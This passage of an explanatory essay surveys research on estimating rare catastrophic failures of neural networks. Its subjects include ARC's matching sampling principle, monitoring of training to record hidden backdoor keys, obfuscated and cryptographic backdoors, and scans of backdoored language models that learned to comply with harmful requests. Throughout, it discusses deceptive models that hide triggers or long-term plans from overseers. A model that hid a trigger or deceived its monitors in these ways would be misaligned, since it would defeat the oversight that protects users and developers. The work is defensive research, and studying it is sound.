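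A rough estimate is easy, though. Only one of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables makes it false, so a random assignment satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, the assignment satisfies all k of them with probability (7/8)ᵏ. For the three clauses above, this is 67 percent, which is slightly too high. If F was drawn at random, (7/8)ᵏ is exactly the average failure probability over all the possible formulas, so it is a sensible estimate even when nobody can tell whether this particular F has a satisfying assignment.

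The estimate is poor if someone chose F to be satisfiable. With 40 variables and 240 clauses, the estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a random formula has at most a 1.3 percent chance of having any satisfying assignment. But an attacker could pick a secret assignment, draw random clauses, and discard those that the assignment makes false. The resulting formula has at least one satisfying assignment, so the failure probability is at least 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹³, which is 75 times the estimate. Over ten trillion uses, the model would average at least about nine failures, while the estimate implies a 12 percent chance of even one. A computer could quickly solve a formula this small, but the gap is wider for formulas that are too large to solve.

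An analyst might catch this attacker from the formula alone. Throwing away clauses leaves a slight imbalance, because each variable appears with the sign that matches the secret assignment four times in seven. The center describes estimates that use such imbalances. If a variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20, and accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. But a more careful attacker could balance the signs, and no list of known patterns covers every way of choosing a formula.

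Someone who knew how the attacker chose F would not need to look for patterns. In the center's argument, the training process corresponds to the attacker. Because training selected the network, at least one process no slower than training had the information needed for a better estimate. The center hopes to run a second process alongside training. This process would start with the right estimate for a random network and revise it as training changes the weights.

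### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center has turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which compares an estimator with random sampling.

Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ, with the catastrophe detector attached, so that it outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Its input x is a string of random bits, which can stand for realistic inputs if the first part of the network turns them into documents or pictures. A tester who averages the outputs of 1/ε² random runs estimates the probability of a catastrophe with an expected squared error of ε²V, where V is the variance of a single output. The estimator, G, must do at least as well in about the same time.

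G must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but G runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation of the pattern, G should answer 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because it has learned about only those 100 inputs. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a fully mathematical statement.

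Under the principle, G receives an explanation π that is at most about as long as the list of weights. For example, π might be the fact that a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten. G can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits and calculate the exact average output, which might be about 49 percent. A sampler would need about 10,000 runs just to distinguish that average from 50 percent.

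An explanation π could state the answer without explaining it. To prevent this, the center gives the network a second input, a context c, which works like a question chosen at random after π is fixed. There are about 10¹⁸ possible 60-bit contexts, so an explanation with a trillion numbers cannot list all the answers.

Let p(θ, c) be the average output of M_θ in context c over random x, and V(θ, c) the variance. The first form of the principle is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is a short explanation π with which, for every ε > 0,

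average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − p(θ, c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(θ, c).

This covers all weights, including obfuscated ones. It is still compatible with the proofs about obfuscation because it requires only that π exist, not that anyone can find it. For a network with a hidden trigger, π could contain the trigger.

The second form, which the center calls "train and explain", adds a way of producing π.

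| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the random choice of training examples at each step |
| T | The training algorithm, which turns the seed into weights, θ = T(s) |
| E | The explaining algorithm, which turns the same seed into an explanation, π = E(s) |
| c | A random context |
| ε | The tolerance, which allows G about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network |
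| G | The estimator, which receives T(s), E(s), c and ε |

Every architecture must have an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant factor longer than T and satisfies, for every ε > 0,

average over s and c of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − p(T(s), c))² ≤ ε² × average over s and c of V(T(s), c).

Because T and E share a seed, E can follow the exact training run that produced the weights. The bound holds on average over s, so G may do badly on a few unlucky training runs. If E takes as long as T, training a model costs developers twice as much, which the center considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The first form is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can search for the worst possible weights and E for the most helpful explanation.

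### Recording a key that the weights hide

The Alignment Research Center's impossibility proof gives one reason to monitor training. The obfuscated circuit hides the attacker's secret key, but the computation that produced the circuit had to use the key, and the center points out that a defender who had it would win easily.

An explaining algorithm with access to the training process T can use information that is hidden in the weights. Suppose T reads a 128-bit secret z from the start of its random seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch z into a 256-bit string r. T then builds a network that contains r and fails whenever a certain part of the input is a string that the generator stretches into r. It uses the rest of its random bits to train and obfuscate the network. Someone with only the weights cannot efficiently tell that any input can trigger the failure.

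E receives the same seed, so it reads z from the first 128 bits. It writes in π that the network fails when z appears in the relevant place and otherwise behaves like the honestly trained version. G then only has to calculate the probability that z will appear. If all 128 bits are random, this is 2⁻¹²⁸, ignoring the negligible chance that another seed gives the same r. If the context correctly supplies all but ten of them, it is 1/1,024. Neither algorithm has to undo the obfuscation or invert the generator.

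The same record would help with distributions that nobody else can sample, such as documents containing the secret. The principle's error bound assumes that x consists of random bits, so it does not cover these documents, but anyone who has z can write one.

G cannot check that π is true. The center accepts this because some useful facts about training have no short proof. Suppose T draws a million functions that each label 10,000 inputs by tossing a fair coin, then keeps the function that outputs 1 most often. A typical function outputs 1 on about 50 percent of inputs, but the selected one does so on about 52.4 percent. E can describe the search in one sentence, but G would have to repeat much of it to confirm the description. The center estimates that explanations G could verify would multiply G's running time by the length of θ, making it far too slow for a network with a trillion weights.

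A developer who writes and runs E can reasonably trust the explanation π. A bank that gets both the network and π from the same contractor doesn't have that assurance, because a contractor willing to plant a backdoor could also leave it out of π.

In June 2026 Michael Winer of ARC made the stronger claim that "training-process monitoring is necessary to create adversarially robust probes". Winer argues that an estimator must record each piece of structure as training adds it, because someone could obfuscate the finished weights. When the model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer, or learns a rule of thumb about which moves to prefer in a particular Go position, the estimator should add that to its explanation. The model could then not base a harmful plan on something the estimator had missed.

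The obfuscation theorem supports the claim that weights alone can be insufficient, but it does not show that a record of training would be sufficient. In the example with z, the secret is in a known place in the seed, and T handles it as a separate string, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers slightly at each step. A complete log of those changes might be as hard to interpret as the final weights. Winer acknowledges that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and considers continued failure to find one a serious warning sign.

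### When answering zero is good enough

The error bound is weakest for rare failures. If a network fails with probability p, the variance of its output is p(1 − p), and an estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p². This is within the bound whenever

p² ≤ ε²p(1 − p), which means p ≤ ε²/(1 + ε²).

For small ε, the threshold is almost exactly ε². If G has time for a million runs, ε² is one in a million, and an estimate of 0 is acceptable for any failure probability below about that. A failure with a 40-bit trigger is roughly a million times rarer. To make 0 unacceptable for it, a developer would have to set ε² below 9 × 10⁻¹³ and allow G the time of more than a trillion runs, and random testing with that many runs would probably find the failure anyway.

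Averaging over seeds does not change the threshold. Suppose a share q of training runs produce a network that fails with probability p, and the rest produce networks that never fail. The average squared error from always answering 0 is then qp², and the average variance of a single fail-or-not outcome is qp(1 − p), so q cancels in their ratio.

Averaging over contexts can make the guarantee even weaker. Suppose most contexts concern something the network does half the time. The average variance is then about ¼, and with ε² at one in a million, the bound allows an average squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. G could output 0 when the true value is 1 for one context in four million and still satisfy the bound. A developer asking about one particular kind of catastrophe did not choose that question at random, and it could be among the exceptions. A researcher at the center wrote in 2026 that answering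 a very specific question, one that takes n bits to specify, may require another n bits of advice.

To detect rare triggers, an estimator has to beat sampling by a wide margin, which the principle does not guarantee. The Alignment Research Center expects estimators to do so for trained networks because these networks have so much structure. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get the joint probability, 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

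The center reasons that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on every network only by using structure well, so it should have a bigger advantage on networks with more structure. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the error bound. The center expects even the best mechanistic estimate to be only slightly better than sampling for some range of ε, and it expects large gains on trained networks only when ε is not tiny. Its demonstrations so far are mostly for networks with random weights, which have little structure to exploit.

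### Finding the explaining algorithm

Even if the bound were strong enough for rare triggers, the developer would still have to find E. The principle is that for every T there is an E, so each training algorithm may need a different one. When T reads z from its seed, anyone who knows this can easily write a suitable E. But a bank that receives the contractor's training program would first have to work out which lines plant the backdoor.

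The contractor could make that infeasible by also obfuscating the training program and writing z into it instead of drawing z from the seed. Every seed would then give a network with the same trigger. A suitable E would still exist, because some program also has z written into it, so the principle would be true. But only the contractor would know how to write that program, so the bank would be no safer.

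Developers who use ordinary training software don't face this problem, but they may face a milder one with their data. The seed determines which examples T draws, and the collection it draws from is part of T. If an attacker used a secret key to prepare poisoned examples, the key doesn't have to appear in the seed or the program.

How much this matters depends on what the network learns from the examples. By Kaneko's theorem on poisoned data, examples that could teach a network to recognize triggers could also teach a defender. The defender could then estimate how often natural inputs are triggers, even without the key needed to produce a trigger.

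Winer is willing to treat the source of the data as a black box. Training has shaped the network's weights to look good to people and possibly to deceive them, but nothing similar has shaped the world that produces the data. An estimator may therefore learn from samples how often users ask for help with homework or relationships, as long as it analyzes the network mechanistically. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning. It may also have to cover text written by other models, since Cloud and colleagues found that a model's number sequences can pass on a preference that is not visible in them.

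The center's post on the principle also leaves open whether an explaining process would have enough time. The center has considered using a compressed description of the network as its explanation, but training may find weights with special structure faster than any method can find the compression that reveals that structure.

Matolcsi raises the practical problem that a company might build its new models on a base model it trained years earlier, when nobody was recording explanations. As Matolcsi understands the center's position, this could make the plan fail, and the center might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

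### Who has to see the random numbers

In Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoors, the contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Monitoring therefore has to start by the time those numbers are generated.

Suppose E receives the numbers that the contractor feeds into the training algorithm. They look like ordinary random draws, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even when the contractor reveals these numbers. The principle's error bound does not protect against this, because it is an average over honestly drawn seeds. E could record the backdoor key only if it had access to the earlier step, in which the contractor picked a secret direction and drew weights to fit it.

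A client could instead make sure that the random numbers are honest. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this as part of verified training, in which the contractor also proves that it ran the agreed algorithm:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The contractor proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together by a coin-flipping protocol.

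In a simple coin-flipping protocol, each server commits to a random string that it cannot change later and that the others cannot yet read. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 in each position where an odd number of them have a 1. The result is random if at least one server is honest and no server can withdraw after seeing the other strings.

If the random numbers were generated honestly, the random-feature weights would not contain the secret layered structure. The first layer of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's deep networks would still have collisions, but nobody would have a key to them.

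Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it a more serious limitation that the proof is only suited to contractors that supply nothing but computing power. If a bank also relies on the contractor's expertise, the contractor chooses the algorithm, and a proof that it followed its own algorithm gives the bank little assurance. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case for future work.

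Verified training does not address deceptive alignment. A developer who trains a model in-house already controls the random numbers, and the worry is that training will produce a deceptive model even when nobody has tampered with the algorithm or the seed.

### Whether an explanation always exists

Both forms of the principle assume that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers similarly proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

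For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ counterexamples. The chance of having none is roughly e to the power of −2ⁿ, which is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have none for an obvious reason, such as the circuit that flips every bit.

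The conjecture is that an efficient verifier can check explanations for this coincidence. Every circuit with the coincidence must have an explanation of polynomial length that the verifier accepts, and 99 percent of random circuits must have no such explanation. If the figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

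Obfuscation alone would not refute the conjecture. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has an explanation, the new explanation can consist of the original circuit, its explanation and the obfuscator's random bits. The verifier repeats the obfuscation and checks that the result matches. But someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may be unable to find any of this, so the conjecture could be true without helping a developer who did not see how the circuit was made. If the conjecture is false, ARC may give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs and change direction.

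### What training "knows"

ARC often describes its goal as knowing at least as much as the model does, or as much as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does. Matolcsi, whose critique ARC recommends, worked there for more than a year and writes that he still cannot explain what it means for SGD to know a probability.

His example is the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. The reply could reach that ending by very many unlikely routes, and Matolcsi sees no clear sense in which training gives us information about their total probability. He finds it clearer to ask what probability a scheming model assigns to the signal it is waiting for. But extracting that number means getting the model to reveal something it would rather hide, which is the problem the center started with.

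Matolcsi also asks which facts an explanation may take for granted. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights contain no deeper reason. Accepting "the model behaves well when asked to" as a similar regularity that needs no explanation would let a deceptive model through. An explaining algorithm could also explain too much. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected, the algorithm could waste time deriving a theory of gravity that the model never learned.

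A researcher who had returned to the center replied in 2026 that it had once been willing to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, but now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. An estimator should be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing the queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent. Unstructured details don't need to be in π, because G can work through more of them as it gets more time.

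On this view, only facts about the data remain unexplained, and the estimator should prefer simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the estimator would not adopt it as a fact about the data. The researcher also defines the information available to training more precisely. Gradient descent learns by reducing the loss, so an explanation with all the facts about the data needed to predict the loss should include everything the model could have learned about the data.

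This answers much of the objection about what to take for granted. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because the center can no longer dismiss an unexplained computation as a brute fact. The researcher accepts that more work is needed to separate facts about the data from tests of the network, and to decide which facts about the data to model.

The reply is less convincing for rare triggers. A model's plan for 2032 may have no effect on its training loss, so an explanation could predict that loss perfectly and still omit the plan. The center would have to answer that a full account of the network's computation would include the plan, but checking an explanation against the training loss cannot show whether it includes the plan.

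## Experiments on planted backdoors and on estimators of rare failures

Experiments can test some of this theory on networks whose rare failures are already known. Some researchers plant a backdoor and see how hard it is to find. Others run a small network billions of times to measure how often it gives some rare output, then test whether an estimator can approximate that frequency with far less computation. Few studies combine the two approaches, and none of the estimator studies below used a network with a cryptographic trigger.

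### Collisions in pictures of clothing

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved that an attacker can hide collisions in certain deep networks, and they built a small example in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The example uses Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. A fixed random matrix compresses the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, and trained layers then turn those into a longer numerical description. The theorem requires that the later layers not stretch some directions much more than others, so a penalty during training discourages this.

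The network learned its task reasonably well despite these restrictions. A simple classifier that reads the descriptions labels about 89 percent of test pictures correctly, compared with at most about 84 percent for purely linear models. The researchers then added a scaled-up version of the backdoor key to make the change to a picture larger. They first had to make the pictures greyer to keep every pixel between black and white, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 percent.

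In an example from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, the descriptions of an ankle boot and its altered copy are much closer together than those of two different ankle boots. They report that they can make this distance orders of magnitude smaller than the distance between other pictures of the same kind of clothing, depending on how well hidden the backdoor has to be. They did not estimate how well hidden it was in this network.

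At this size, the theorem gives an attacker little assurance. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the bound on the total variation distance is √(256/784), or about 0.57, which would let an observer do much better than guess. The guaranteed strength is at most 2^(784/256)/√(784 × 256), or about 0.02, which guarantees nothing. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that networks of this kind can do useful work, but the theorem does not account for any security it may have.

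The researchers tested how hard collisions are to find in a simpler network, a single random layer with 100 inputs. With 10, 20 or 30 outputs, the planted vector gave an output of length between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best results from three quick search algorithms were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13, which are 200 million to 400 million times larger.

A fourth algorithm, LLL, is a classic method for finding short vectors in lattices, and it recovers the planted vector if the attacker makes the collision too exact. In tests with up to 50 inputs and three outputs for every ten inputs, LLL failed when the collision was no more exact than 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of outputs. With 50 inputs and 15 outputs, that is 10⁻⁵. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices.

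The statistical guarantee does not hold for collisions as exact as those in the 100-input tests. The counting argument behind the theorem implies that an honest matrix with 100 inputs and ten outputs should have about 2¹⁰⁰ × (10⁻⁹)¹⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, vectors that collide to within 10⁻⁹. Finding one would therefore prove that someone had planted it, and an observer with unlimited time could find it. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient observer could, but they have not proved this. They found that each row of a backdoored matrix passed a standard test for normally distributed numbers, but this is weak evidence because the test does not take the secret direction into account.

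### Backdoors in practical image classifiers

Other researchers have planted backdoors in the kinds of image classifier that people use. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented a signature backdoor for modern classifiers and argued that nobody can detect it by querying alone. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, tested a backdoor in ResNet and Vision Transformer models and found that none of five established defences removed it without ruining the model. They only conjecture that it is undetectable from the weights.

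Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues do have a proof of undetectability for their backdoor in pre-trained classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues point out that it compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. The proof does not cover the case where a client expects the original weights. The same problem arose with obfuscated classifiers, where the honest seller also had to deliver an unusual classifier.

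### Scanning language models for triggers

A 2026 benchmark by Hughes, Xing and colleagues tests how well defenders can find much simpler backdoors. They trained a few hundred language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a planted trigger, such as a particular word. One group of models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, learned to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the behaviour because every language model contains countless harmless rules of the same form as a backdoor. For example, a model that answers in Spanish when the prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor. In the estimation problem, the catastrophe detector C specifies the bad behaviour.

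One simple defence is to attach many candidate words to harmful requests and see which words make the model comply. The researchers tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random entries from the vocabulary. In most models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other strings, and in one model the trigger ranked only in the middle of the candidates. The training that installed the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

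More elaborate searches also often missed the planted trigger. A method that follows the model's gradients to build a harmful prompt never recovered it, and neither did a version that also used the model's internal representation of refusal. Both found generic jailbreaks instead. A third method, which measures how sharply a word disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

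It was easier to see that something was wrong with the models. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by −7.5 to +10 points from those of models fine-tuned on clean data, although scores on three other tests barely changed. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a company would release models this visibly damaged. They treat the backdoor benchmark as a minimum standard, since a defence that fails on these backdoors will probably fail on better ones.

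An estimate of failure probability has to include every input that causes the failure, whether or not the weakness was planted. Finding a generic jailbreak instead of the planted trigger is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The estimate goes wrong only if the search misses inputs that account for much of the total probability. The planted trigger could account for that much if it is common in D, but then ordinary testing would probably find it.

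### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested estimators using a simple definition of failure, which is that a language model outputs a particular target token t. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model reads a string of them and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. It outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input.

The experiments used three small transformer language models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish text fragments and snippets of Python code that end in a colon. Each token in an input was drawn independently of the others, so the inputs looked incoherent.

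To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator was limited to roughly 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, runs of the model. In that many runs on random inputs, the model would output even the most common target less than once on average.

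Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more likely, then weight the results to correct for this. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under D, each success with that input counts as 1/1,000. The two methods differ in how they choose the new distribution.

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to work out how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average. It then makes helpful tokens more likely, one position at a time.
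- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** considers the whole input. It gives an input x a probability proportional to D(x) · e^(Mₜ(x)/T), where D(x) is its original probability, Mₜ(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the method favours high logits. It explores this distribution with a random walk that changes one token per step. This lets it exploit combinations, such as a target that is likely only when the last two tokens match.

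The other two use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which does not require an input that produces the target.

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** records the model's last internal vector on 65,536 random inputs. It splits each vector into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the fraction that would make the model output t.
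- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a bell curve to it, and estimates how often the gap would close.

QLD's advantage over random sampling depends on how much each part contributes to the rare output. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples to detect an event of probability p, instead of 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If one part alone determines whether the output occurs, QLD is no better than random sampling.

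Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. Squared error would be tiny for either mistake at these probabilities. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw outputs with a fitted curve of the form axᶜ + b. The averages over the eight distributions were as follows.

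| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The best constant guess replaces random sampling, which would almost always return zero. Both importance sampling methods beat both methods based on activations, and MHIS had the lowest loss on the largest model. Its estimates there were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 is about the same as that of an estimator that was always 11 times too high, or always almost four times too low. Results also varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS's loss ranged from 0.55 to 2.30.

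QLD's weakness was its assumption that the two parts are independent. Many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it never matched importance sampling. The same weakness appears in the Alignment Research Center's toy example with 20 directions, but here the experimenters could measure its effect.

Two features of the experiment make its results less certain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate used as its true probability could easily be off by half. The fitted curves also use the known probabilities of other target tokens from the same distribution, and a developer worried about a catastrophe nobody has seen would have no comparable data.

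Wu and Hilton point out that the task is unrealistic, since a developer who feared one particular token could block it. They are worried about failures that involve long outputs or plans. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced importance sampling methods might have done better than these two. The researchers did not try them because they were more interested in methods that work without finding a failing input.

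Every target in this experiment was an output that random inputs had already produced, and gradients gave the search some guidance. A backdoor triggered by a cryptographic signature offers neither advantage, so the success of importance sampling here is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker.

### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

More recently, Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ICML 2026). Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer 9,999 times may get a harmful one the next time.

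The method creates an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and samples from that version. It weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability of writing it. On tests of misuse and misalignment, the method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one such answer.

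This is a practical improvement, but the probabilities are far larger than those in Wu and Hilton's experiment, and the source of randomness is different. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and vary the answer, while the failure probability of a backdoored network depends mostly on whether the prompt contains a trigger. If the prompt has no trigger, better sampling of the answers will not show how the model behaves when one is present.

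### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A developer can also extrapolate from how close a model came to failing in tests to the much larger number of inputs it will see in use. Suppose a model must never reveal a password. For each test prompt, the developer computes the probability p that the model would reveal the password and converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. A method by Jones and colleagues takes the highest scores, usually the top ten, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of how often prompts exceed each score.

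For example, suppose that in 1,000 tests the tenth-highest score is −3 and the highest is −2, which corresponds to only a 0.06 percent chance of revealing the password. The score rises by 1 from about one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, so extending the line gives a score of −1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0 for one in 100,000. A score of 0 means a 37 percent chance of revealing the password, so the developer has predicted a serious failure without observing one.

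Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyse when such forecasts go wrong. When the method uses the top ten scores and extrapolates by a typical amount, it tends to overestimate scores, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate them when the tests miss a rare kind of input on which the model does much worse.

A backdoor is an extreme case of this. A network with a signature backdoor gets the same forecast as the honest network, because the test inputs carry no valid signatures. The method works when failures get gradually worse towards the tail, but with a cryptographic check there is no gradual worsening to detect.

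Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their failures easier to forecast. They tried this on a language model with a password and on a program that moves through a grid while avoiding hazards. Both experiments included a rare type of difficult input that a small test set would usually miss but that would appear about three times on average in deployment. Fine-tuning substantially reduced forecast error on new inputs without harming performance on the main task. However, the training data included examples of the difficult type, and a developer without the backdoor key cannot supply examples of a cryptographic trigger.

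### Random networks

The Alignment Research Center has since had more success with methods that never search for a failing input, though on much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as a ReLU, to each number in the result. The estimator receives the weights of a particular network and has to calculate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

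The method, called cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the whole input distribution through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how the distribution departs from a normal one. At each layer, the method updates all cumulants up to some order K. The matrix step is straightforward, but the ReLU step has to be approximated. Raising K usually makes the result more accurate but always takes more computation.

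Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, a version of the method matches the accuracy of random sampling with about n times less computation, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. For eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

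The researchers also tested rare events by making the network's last step output 1 if a number exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. With four hidden layers and K = 3, cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than always estimating zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times smaller than that threshold, or around two in a million. It outperformed the other methods they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than the threshold, or around two in 100 million.

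This is the clearest example so far of an estimator that far outperforms sampling by analysing the weights. It also partly answers the worry that the matching sampling principle, the center's conjecture that such methods can at least equal sampling, is too weak for rare events, because the advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer. But a number exceeding a threshold in a random network is a smooth kind of rare event, in which many small contributions happen to add up. The guarantees assume that the weights contain no deliberate structure, and a planted check adds such structure.

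Wu and colleagues say that trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary both remain open problems. They expect both to require access to the process that produced the weights. They also made a first attempt at using the estimates for training, in which they taught one small random network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

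### A public contest

The method's trouble with deep networks led the Alignment Research Center to ask for outside help. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces a contest on the same problem, hosted by AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. The contest allows any method, including sampling, and ranks entries mainly by squared error. The center said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

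AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1, the first main round, tended to be variations of sampling, although the organisers were still re-evaluating the entries. The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 runs. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 carried $100,000 in prizes and closed on 17 October 2026.

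The change makes sense given how the errors seem to grow. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 but only 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks where their method clearly beat sampling. The Phase 1 result therefore shows that the center's approach had not yet solved the problem of depth on the simplest kind of network, but it does not show that sampling is the best possible approach for deep networks.

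### Very small trained networks

Training makes estimation harder even in tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The goal is to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights with less error than sampling gives for the same amount of computation.

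For a network with ten parameters that compares two numbers, researchers could calculate the error rate almost exactly. They worked out where the network's decision boundary lies and found that about one input in 13,000 falls between it and the correct boundary. Confirming this by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, their method roughly matched sampling.

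The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The researchers identified what several of its neurons compute, including the largest number seen so far, but most of the others were too entangled to explain. They could not use this partial understanding to produce an estimate as good as sampling. The center would consider it a major breakthrough to do so for most of the larger networks in the collection. Nobody tried to hide anything in these networks, and the quantity being estimated is ordinary accuracy, not the probability of a rare failure.

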